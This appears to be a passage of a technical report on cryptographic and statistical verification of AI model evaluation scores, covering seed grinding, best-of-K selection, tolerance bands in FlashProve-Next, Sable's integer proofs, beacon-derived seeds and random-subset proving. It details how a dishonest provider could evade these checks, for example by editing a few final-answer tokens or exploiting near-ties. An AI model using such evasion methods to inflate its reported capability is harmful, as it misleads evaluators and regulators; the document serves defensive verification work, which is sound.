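Even a wrong seed gives the right token most of the time, because the model is nearly certain about many tokens, but the mismatches it does produce are much larger. The average score with a wrong seed was between 0.27 and 0.51, compared with at most 0.02 for the right seed in vLLM. About 100 to 500 tokens were enough to detect a wrong seed reliably. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models, the AUC with false alarms limited to 1% was 0.87 for 30 tokens, 0.998 for 100 and 1.000 for 300.

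Token-DiFR tests whether a reply follows a given seed, but not who chose the seed. A provider that tries 1,000 seeds and reports the best one will therefore match that seed as well as an honest provider. The test becomes useful against grinding when the seed comes from a client nonce or a beacon. For a model with public weights, it then takes much less computation than a cryptographic proof. The conference abstract of *DiFR* adds that synchronized seeds let a verifier check any logged request afterwards. This works against grinding only if the log also shows where each seed came from.

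At temperature zero, the test needs no seed and no cooperation from the provider. Karvonen and colleagues used it to check five public services that offered Llama 3.1 8B. They warn that a dishonest provider could run the full model for temperature-zero requests and a cheaper one for the rest.

### Tests without a shared seed

Some tests compare activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes a text. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) has the provider store 258 bytes of compressed activations for every 32 tokens. A verifier with the model's weights recomputes the activations from the text and compares them with the stored ones. In the paper's tests, this caught every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, but Karvonen and colleagues found that its single threshold failed to detect small changes such as rounding the weights.

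Matching activations show that the model produces those activations when run on the text, but not that the model wrote the text. A provider could write a reply by hand, run it through the model and store the correct activations. It could also sample a thousand replies and pick the best one, which the test can't detect because every reply has correct activations.

Other tests check whether the replies look like typical output of the model. One that Karvonen and colleagues describe generates about 100 replies to each prompt on a local copy and checks how the service's tokens rank among the model's predictions. Selection does change the distribution of replies, but there is a limit to how much. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(Q/P) over replies from the selected distribution Q, where P is the original one. For the best of K independent replies, it is at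 most

ln K − (K − 1)/K

nats (units of information based on the natural logarithm). This is 0.19 for K = 2, 1.40 for K = 10 and 5.91 for K = 1,000.

Researchers had long used this formula as the exact value. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, showed that it is only an upper bound. To see why it holds, order the possible replies from worst to best and give each a stretch of the line from 0 to 1 as long as its probability. Sampling a reply then means picking a random point v, and keeping the best of K replies means keeping the largest of K points. The largest point has density K·v^(K−1), so its divergence from a uniform point is

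∫ K v^(K−1) · ln(K v^(K−1)) dv = ln K + (K − 1) · E[ln v] = ln K − (K − 1)/K

because ln v averages −1/K for the largest point. Converting the point into a reply discards its exact position within the stretch, and discarding information can't increase the divergence. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) uses this kind of argument to prove the same bound for more general models.

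The bound is nearly exact if every reply is very improbable and no two have the same score. It can be far too high if replies are scored only as right or wrong. Beirami and colleagues give the example of two equally likely outcomes, where the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however large K is.

The bound applies to the whole reply, so the best of 1,000 replies of 4,000 tokens differs from ordinary output by about 0.0015 nats per token. If the provider selects among whole runs, the same 5.9 nats are spread over all 200 replies. A test of writing style or word frequencies will then detect very little. If its result correlates at 0.1 with the benchmark score, choosing the best of 1,000 runs shifts that result by only a third of a standard deviation. A test that flags 1% of honest runs would flag about 2% of the selected runs.

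Grading fresh replies is a much better test. In the 200-question example, a provider that chose among ten seeds per question would score about 70%, and a verifier that ran the model itself would get about 50%. The difference is over six times its standard deviation. But a verifier that can do this already has an honest score, so it doesn't need the provider's. The test also can't prove milder selection, such as reporting the best of 16 whole runs. The best run is typically 1.77 standard deviations above the average, and about one honest run in 26 scores that high by luck.

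### How many replies a tolerance allows

Suppose the verifier accepts either of two tokens at 2% of positions, because rounding could have produced either one. A 1,000-token reply then has about 20 such positions, and the provider can choose among 2^20, or about a million, acceptable replies.

This estimate uses the rate of honest mismatches to approximate the number of near-ties. The real number may be higher, since two machines often agree on a near-tie by chance, and Karvonen and colleagues found that there are sometimes three candidates. The estimate also assumes that each changed token leads to text with about as many near-ties as before. The million replies aren't independent draws, because swapping one word for a synonym near the end will rarely change the answer to a mathematics problem, although a different first step may change everything after it.

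The provider needs far fewer than a million replies. Four early near-ties give it 16 versions, and if those behaved like independent draws, the expected score in the 200-question example would be almost 70%.

Pooling results across many tokens limits how much a provider can exploit this freedom. If 2% of tokens normally differ on re-running, 10,000 tokens should contain about 200 mismatches, with a standard deviation of 14. A provider that raised the rate to 4% would produce about 400 and fail the test.

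Sparing use is much harder to detect. At 4,000 tokens per reply, the benchmark has 800,000 tokens and about 16,000 honest mismatches, with a standard deviation of about 125. Each reply has about 80 near-ties, and the provider can make an alternative reply by changing just one of them. The model gets about 40 of the 80 uncertain questions wrong on the first try. If an alternative is right half the time, the provider can find a correct one for nearly all of these questions, adding one mismatch each time. This raises the score by 20 points but adds only about 40 mismatches to the total, far too few to notice.

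Using the same hardware as the provider still leaves the provider some choice of tokens. For Qwen3-30B-A3B on matching GPUs, about one token in 1,000 differed, which amounts to about four near-ties in a 4,000-token reply. The tolerance has to be zero to remove the choice completely. Alternatively, a verifier with the weights can generate its own reply from the seed and score that, which means running the evaluation itself.

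### FlashProve-Next's band and threshold

A verifier without the weights can't recompute the logits, so Song puts the tolerance inside the proof. If each logit in the proof could differ from the service's by up to R, the width of the tolerance band is roughly

δ = 2R/T + 2^−11

The proof accepts a given token with probability at most about (1 + 2δ)π + δπ_b over the random noise, where π is the token's probability and π_b is its bucket's probability.

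At T = 1, Song estimates a band of about 0.0025 if the service computes its logits with 32 bits, and 0.08 to 0.24 with 16 bits. If a token has a probability of 10% and is alone in its bucket, an exact rule would accept it 10% of the time. The 32-bit band raises this to at most 10.1%, and the 16-bit band to between 12.4% and 17.2%. Song therefore requires 32-bit logits. The band widens at lower temperatures, to about 0.01 at T = 0.2. Song hasn't measured it for models with around 70 billion parameters.

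If every bucket held one possible token, these probabilities would add up to at most 1 + 3δ acceptable tokens per step. This allows up to 7.5 extra choices in 1,000 tokens with 32-bit logits, and 240 to 720 with 16-bit ones. Buckets with several likely tokens allow more. In one of Song's tests with a logit error of 0.1, the rule accepted 2.6 tokens per step on average. At 7.5 extra choices per 1,000 tokens, even the narrow band could give a provider about 30 in a 4,000-token reply, easily enough for sparing selection.

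Song's default threshold leaves far more room for cheating, because the security guarantee covers only replies in which at least half of the generated tokens break the sampling rule.

The spot checks are stricter in practice than this guarantee, because a proof fails if any selected token breaks the rule. With the default of 105 checked tokens, a reply in which a fraction f of the tokens are false passes one attempt with probability (1 − f)^105. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 raises the number of checked tokens to 691.

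| False tokens in a 4,000-token reply | Chance of passing with 105 checks | Chance of passing with 691 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92% | 60% |
| 40 | 35% | 0.1% |
| 400 | 0.002% | Practically zero |

If an attempt fails, the provider can try again with a different salt in its commitment, which selects different tokens to check. The default guarantee accounts for up to 2^64 such attempts, which is why it starts at such a high fraction.

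Three false tokens may be enough to inflate an evaluation score. A provider could generate the model's reasoning honestly and then replace the final number with the correct one. Unlike choosing a seed, this also works on the 60 questions that the model never gets right, so the score in the example could rise from 50% to 100%. Each edited reply would pass after an average of 1.1 attempts with the default checks and 1.7 with the stricter threshold.

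Checking the sampling rule at every token of a 4,000-token reply would require 8 to 15 billion committed numbers, by Song's per-token estimate, compared with 1.47 billion in one of Song's complete proofs for a small model. Even then, the provider could falsify the few internal values from which the proof computes the logits for the final answer, because the default threshold for errors in the model's computation is also one half. FlashProve-Next can therefore show that a provider didn't substitute a much cheaper model for most of the computation, but its guarantee is too weak for a score that depends on a few tokens.

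### The accuracy cost of an exact model

Solberg avoids the tolerance by replacing the floating-point model with one that uses only integers. Integer addition gives the same sum in any order, and Sable's definition specifies every rounding step, so only one reply is valid unless a number leaves its range. In a scan of 296,960 tokens from WikiText-2, no number left its range in any of the three models tested.

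However, the integer version is a different model from the 16-bit original and is somewhat less accurate. The table compares both with a common 8-bit floating-point version, FP8. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Agreement is the share of positions at which a version's top token matches the original's.

| Model | Version | Perplexity above the original | Agreement | MMLU | GSM8K |
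|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 16-bit original | – | – | 83.2% | 88.6% |
| | FP8 | 0.7% | 95.5% | 83.0% | 88.4% |
| | Sable integer | 8.3% | 86.3% | 81.8% | 88.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 16-bit original | – | – | 81.8% | 93.9% |
| | FP8 | 0.5% | 94.8% | 81.9% | 94.3% |
| | Sable integer | 6.6% | 82.4% | 80.4% | 92.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 16-bit original | – | – | 79.6% | 92.7% |
| | FP8 | 0.3% | 95.9% | 79.3% | 92.2% |
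| | Sable integer | 1.9% | 88.7% | 78.0% | 91.4% |

The benchmark losses of 0.6 to 1.7 points are much smaller than the 20 points a provider could gain in the example by exploiting a tolerance. They are also the same for every provider, so they don't reward cheating.

Part of the loss comes from storing the queries and keys, two sets of numbers used in attention, with only 8 bits. For Qwen2.5-32B, using 12 bits would remove 37% of the perplexity gap, but Solberg estimates that it would increase proving time by 30% for 4,096 tokens and by 68% for 16,384. For the two Qwen3 models, dividing the available range better between queries and keys removed 23% and 53% of the gap and raised MMLU scores by about three points, without adding proving time.

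A small change in a benchmark score can hide a larger change in behaviour. On GSM8K, the original Qwen3-32B began 92 of its 1,319 answers in an informal, step-by-step style. The integer version began 527 that way, yet its accuracy was only 1.7 points lower. These runs used no chat template, which may have made the style less stable. Even so, a test of refusals or tone could easily be more sensitive to such a shift than a mathematics test.

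A score for the integer version applies directly to users only if the developer also serves that version. Otherwise, the evaluator can run both versions, without proofs, on the same questions and publish the difference. In the 200-question example, the difference between one run of each would have a standard deviation of 3.2 points, which is too large for the evaluator to detect a loss of one or two points. With 16 runs of each, the standard deviation would fall to 0.8 points.

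## A complete evaluation, from commitments to a checked score

This example combines the measures described so far into one protocol. The developer of an open model with 32 billion parameters wants to publish the model's score on the 200-question benchmark, using Sable for the proofs and drand's quicknet beacon for the randomness. The model always gets the same 60 questions right, always gets another 60 wrong, and gets the other 80 right half the time. It answers each question four times, which gives 800 replies. An independent evaluator wrote the questions and the grading program, and anyone can act as the verifier.

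### The plan and the seeds

Before anyone can know the random numbers, the developer and the evaluator publish a plan M. It contains:

- the commitment to the weights and the digest of Sable's tables and other constants
- the 200 questions in order, the prompt template and any system prompt
- a temperature of 1.0, a limit of 3,500 tokens per reply, and the stop tokens
- the number of samples per question, numbered 1 to 4
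- the grading program
- a deadline for the replies, and the rule that a missing reply counts as wrong
- a quicknet round one day ahead

Several independent services record the hash of M and sign receipts, and a registry accepts only one plan for this evaluation. Solberg commits to the weights once for each model and proof shape (the number and length of the sequences in a proof), so the plan must also specify the shape. Here each proof covers one sequence of up to 4,096 tokens, which leaves room for prompts of up to 597 tokens.

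The grading program has to give a given answer the same grade whenever anyone runs it. If a language model does the grading, the plan should also include its weights, prompt and settings, and the model should use greedy decoding with integer arithmetic. Otherwise the developer could rerun the grader until it accepted more answers.

When the beacon publishes its value ρ, anyone can compute a nonce for sample j of question i:

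n_ij = SHA256(label ‖ SHA256(M) ‖ ρ ‖ i ‖ j)

Sable uses this instead of the client's nonce and hashes it with the weight commitment, the prompt and the decoding policy to produce 800 seeds.

The developer then generates the replies. For Qwen2.5-32B, Solberg's software produces 428.5 tokens per second when it handles 32 requests at once. Even if every reply reached the limit, generating all 2.8 million tokens would take about 1.8 hours and cost $4.50 at the earlier price of $2.50 per GPU-hour. The developer proves each reply, grades it, and publishes everything. Suppose 409 of the 800 replies are correct, for a score of 51.1%.

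### What the verifier checks

| Step | The verifier confirms that | This prevents the developer from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The receipts are older than the named round, and the registry lists no other plan for this evaluation | Picking a past round, or running several plans and publishing the best |
| 2 | The weight commitment and the digest of constants match the public model | Substituting another model or its own tables |
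| 3 | The beacon value has a valid signature for the named round | Inventing a value |
| 4 | All 800 nonces and seeds follow from the plan and the beacon value | Choosing seeds |
| 5 | The tokens of every prompt match the questions and the template | Rewording a prompt to get a new seed, or hiding a system prompt |
| 6 | The decoding settings match the plan, and every reply ends at a stop token or the length limit | Changing a setting to get a new seed, or cutting a reply short |
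| 7 | Every proof is valid | Using a reply from another seed, or editing one |
| 8 | The grading program gives the published grades, and the score is the number of correct replies divided by 800 | Withholding wrong answers or grading generously |

A failure in steps 1 to 4 affects every reply, so the verifier should reject the whole score. An invalid proof affects only one reply, which the verifier can count as wrong.

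Step 2 can fail by accident because Solberg's conversion program uses some floating-point arithmetic, which may round a few near-ties differently on different hardware and so produce a different commitment. If this happens, the verifier can compare the two sets of integer weights to confirm that they differ only at such ties. The developer could have chosen how to round these ties, but only before the beacon round, when it could not tell which choice would give a favorable seed.

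### What it costs

These figures scale Solberg's measurements on one workstation-class GPU to 800 sequences of 4,096 tokens:

| Model | Proving time | Price | Proving time in batches of four | Size of all single proofs | Time to check them on one CPU core |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 20.6 hours | $51 | 14.1 hours | 105 GiB | 4.2 hours |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.1 hours | $68 | 27.0 hours | 129 GiB | 5.9 hours |
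| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 18.8 hours | $47 | 10.1 hours | 83 GiB | 4.5 hours |

For Qwen2.5-32B, each proof takes 92.5 seconds, costs 6.4 cents and is 134.8 MiB long. Batches of four would lower the total price to about $35. They save almost nothing for Qwen3-32B, whose larger attention computation leaves too little GPU memory for one of Sable's optimizations. Solberg could not fully explain the slowdown.

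The current definition of a batch doesn't suit sampled replies, because it requires all the prompts to be the same length and all the replies to be the same length. Four samples of one question share a prompt but rarely have replies of equal length, because they stop at different points. The developer can't sort finished replies into groups of equal length either, since the seeds depend on the grouping. Sable would need a way to pad the shorter replies before an evaluation could use the batch times in the table.

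Reasoning models often produce much longer replies. A sequence of 16,384 tokens takes 397.5 seconds to prove, so 800 of them would take 88 hours and cost about $221. A 32,768-token sequence did not fit in the GPU's 96 GB of memory. Solberg has tested Sable only on models of about 30 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones.

If the weights are public, a verifier with a GPU can check the replies much more cheaply by feeding each one through Sable's integer model in one pass and recomputing every draw. Solberg's software processes a 4,096-token prompt in 1.3 seconds. At that speed, 800 replies take about 17 minutes and cost less than a dollar. The proofs help a verifier without a GPU, but that verifier has to download 105 GiB, over three times the size of the model's 8-bit weights. Recomputing is therefore usually the better choice for open models, and the case for proofs is stronger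 when outsiders can't get the weights.

### Proving a random subset

Proving all the replies costs about eleven times as much as generating them. A cheaper method is to fix all 800 replies first and then let chance decide which ones the developer must prove:

1. After the first beacon round, the developer publishes all 800 replies and their grades by the deadline.
2. The recording services sign receipts for a single hash of the whole set.
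3. A second beacon round, which the plan named at the start, produces a value ρ₂.
4. Everyone computes hash(label ‖ SHA256(M) ‖ ρ₂ ‖ k) for each reply k, and the developer proves the 80 replies with the smallest hashes.

If m of the replies are false, meaning that they don't follow from their seeds, the chance that s proofs miss all of them is

C(800 − m, s) / C(800, s)

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s items from n. Lim and Yong use the same formula for the chunks of a single computation. Each false reply that turns a wrong answer into a right one adds an eighth of a point to the score:

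| False replies | Points added | Chance of catching at least one with 40 proofs ($2.60) | With 80 proofs ($5.10) | With 200 proofs ($12.80) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 5% | 10% | 25% |
| 8 | 1 | 34% | 57% | 90% |
| 16 | 2 | 56% | 82% | 99% |
| 40 | 5 | 88% | 98.7% | Over 99.9% |
| 80 | 10 | 98.7% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Random selection works better for whole replies than for chunks, because a developer has to falsify many replies to raise the score by a useful amount, and each one adds to the risk of getting caught. With chunks, a single false one can change an answer, and in Lim and Yong's test with a 70-billion-parameter model, the selection had only a 1.9% chance of including it. Catching a one-point inflation 95% of the time takes about 250 proofs, which cost $16. A developer who added one point in each of five evaluations, with 80 proofs each, would have a 98.6% chance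 of getting caught at least once.

The penalty must be larger than the points lost by marking the exposed false replies wrong. With 40 false replies and 80 proofs, the proofs cover only four of the false replies on average. If the verifier only marked those four wrong, the developer would keep 4.5 of the 5 points. One failed or missing proof should therefore void the whole score. This is fair to an honest developer, who can rerun a crashed proof as often as necessary because the reply no longer changes.

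The second draw must come after the replies are final. If one beacon value determined both the seeds and the selection, the developer could answer the 80 selected questions honestly and write correct answers to the other 720. Every proof would be valid, and the expected score would be 95%.

If the selection were derived from a hash of the published replies, the developer could run the same search that defeated Lim and Yong's audit of GPT-2. With 40 false replies and 80 proofs, the search would take about 76 attempts on average, each requiring only some hashing.

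Developers can't reduce the proving work much further by also proving only some chunks of each selected reply. Suppose 40 replies are false, each contains one false interior chunk, and checking a selected false reply has a 1.9% chance of revealing that chunk. The chance of catching the developer with 80 selected replies then falls from 98.7% to about 7%.

### Confidential weights

Publishing Sable's proofs would gradually reveal the model's weights. By Solberg's formula, the 800 proofs from one evaluation reveal 2.9% of an encoded copy of the weights, and the proofs from 24 such evaluations would reveal enough to reconstruct all the weights.

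A developer with secret weights needs zero-knowledge proofs and a commitment that hides the weights. The verifier can't recompute this commitment from a public checkpoint, so the developer has to prove once that the committed weights lie in the range that Sable's security proof assumes. To keep the random numbers secret, the developer can commit to a PRF key in the plan and apply the PRF to the beacon value, but the inference proof must then cover that step too. Someone also has to connect the evaluated model to the deployed one, most directly by making the public service prove its ordinary replies against the same commitment.

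Anthropic's FlashProve has some of these parts. Solberg notes that its proofs hide the weights and are about 18.8 MB per request, roughly a seventh the size of Sable's. FlashProve's hiding commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches, far more than the 34 needed for 800 requests in batches of 24. But it works with windows of 1,024 tokens and doesn't check sampling, so it can't yet prove the 800 replies in this example.

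Pogorelec gives FlashProve's overhead as 70 to 95 times ordinary inference. Solberg gives Sable's as 41 to 50 times the matching integer software, but about 90 times a faster 8-bit floating-point service. The two systems' overheads may therefore be closer than their headline figures suggest.

Anthropic suggests that provable inference could help verify compliance with requirements on the pace of AI development. If such a requirement depended on a capability score, a developer could meet it by selecting which replies to report, unless the proofs also covered the seeds.

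### Published systems for proving scores

One way to avoid seed grinding is to score a model on given texts, so that it samples no tokens and needs no seed. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), an auditor chooses an objective, such as how well the model predicts a text. The developer commits to the weights, the auditor then reveals the test texts, and the developer proves the resulting value in zero knowledge. This order prevents the developer from training on the test texts.

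For multiple-choice questions, this approach can be better than sampling. If each answer is a single token, a proof can give the exact probability of the correct answer. The model in the example would score 50%, with no sampling error and nothing for the developer to select.

The approach doesn't extend to questions that a model reasons about before answering, because the probability of a correct answer is then a sum over every text the model might write first, and nobody can compute that sum. Safety tests have a similar problem. Liang and colleagues propose measuring how well the model predicts a set of refusals, but a model can assign those refusals high probability and still comply in some fraction of its replies. An evaluator has to sample replies to estimate that fraction.

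Liang and colleagues also assume that the auditor follows the protocol. An outsider who doesn't trust the auditor can't tell whether the auditor chose texts that favor the developer. A beacon could remove this doubt if its output were used to select the texts from a pool that a third party had already committed to. In tests of the main operations with 512 tokens, proving took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion.

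For the grading step, *Theory Under Construction* (2026) describes zk-nlp-scoring, a program that proves common text-comparison scores, such as BLEU and ROUGE, without showing the verifier the model's replies. This would help an evaluator whose questions and replies have to stay confidential, since the verifier in the protocol above needs the replies to check the grades. However, a proof of correct grading doesn't protect against selected replies. The evaluator would have to link it to inference proofs for the same replies, with seeds from a rule that the developer can't influence.

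### The error of an honest score

Even if every check passes, the score of 51.1% is only an estimate. The model's true average on these questions is 50%, and the extra 1.1 points are luck. The verifier can estimate how much luck to expect from the four samples. If k_i of the four replies to question i are correct, the standard error is the square root of

(1/200²) Σ k_i (4 − k_i) / 48

Questions with zero or four correct replies add nothing to the sum. Of the 80 uncertain questions, about 5 should have no correct replies, 20 should have one, 30 two, 20 three and 5 four. The sum is then 5, and the standard error is √5/200, or 1.12 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly 48.9% to 53.3%. With only one reply per question, the verifier couldn't make this estimate, because it couldn't distinguish a question the model always gets right from a lucky guess.

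That interval applies to these 200 questions. If they are a random sample from a large pool and the reader wants to know the model's score on the whole pool, the choice of questions adds a larger error. The true success rates are 0%, 50% and 100% for 60, 80 and 60 questions, so their standard deviation is 38.7 points. Dividing by √200 gives a standard error of 2.74 points. Together with the sampling error, this makes

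√(1.12² + 2.74²) = 2.96 points

and widens the interval to about 45.3% to 56.9%. More samples would hardly narrow it. Sixteen per question would reduce the combined error only to 2.80 points, at four times the cost. If the pool has enough questions, asking 800 different ones once each would reduce it to 1.77 points for the same number of replies. Four samples per question make more sense when the benchmark has only 200 questions or when the evaluator wants to know how consistent the model is on each.

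Neither interval allows for selection. If a developer can still choose among K whole runs, perhaps because the registry missed a rerun, the published score is too high on average and the first interval is less reliable than it looks:

| K | Expected gain (points) | 95% intervals that contain the true score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 95% |
| 2 | 0.6 | 95% |
| 4 | 1.2 | 90% |
| 16 | 2.0 | 67% |

With K = 2, the interval fails no more often than it should, but almost all of its failures overstate the model's score. With K = 16, it overstates the score in a third of evaluations. One hidden rerun raises the score by about half the sampling error. That matters little for a rough comparison of models, but it could easily determine whether a model near a fixed threshold passes.
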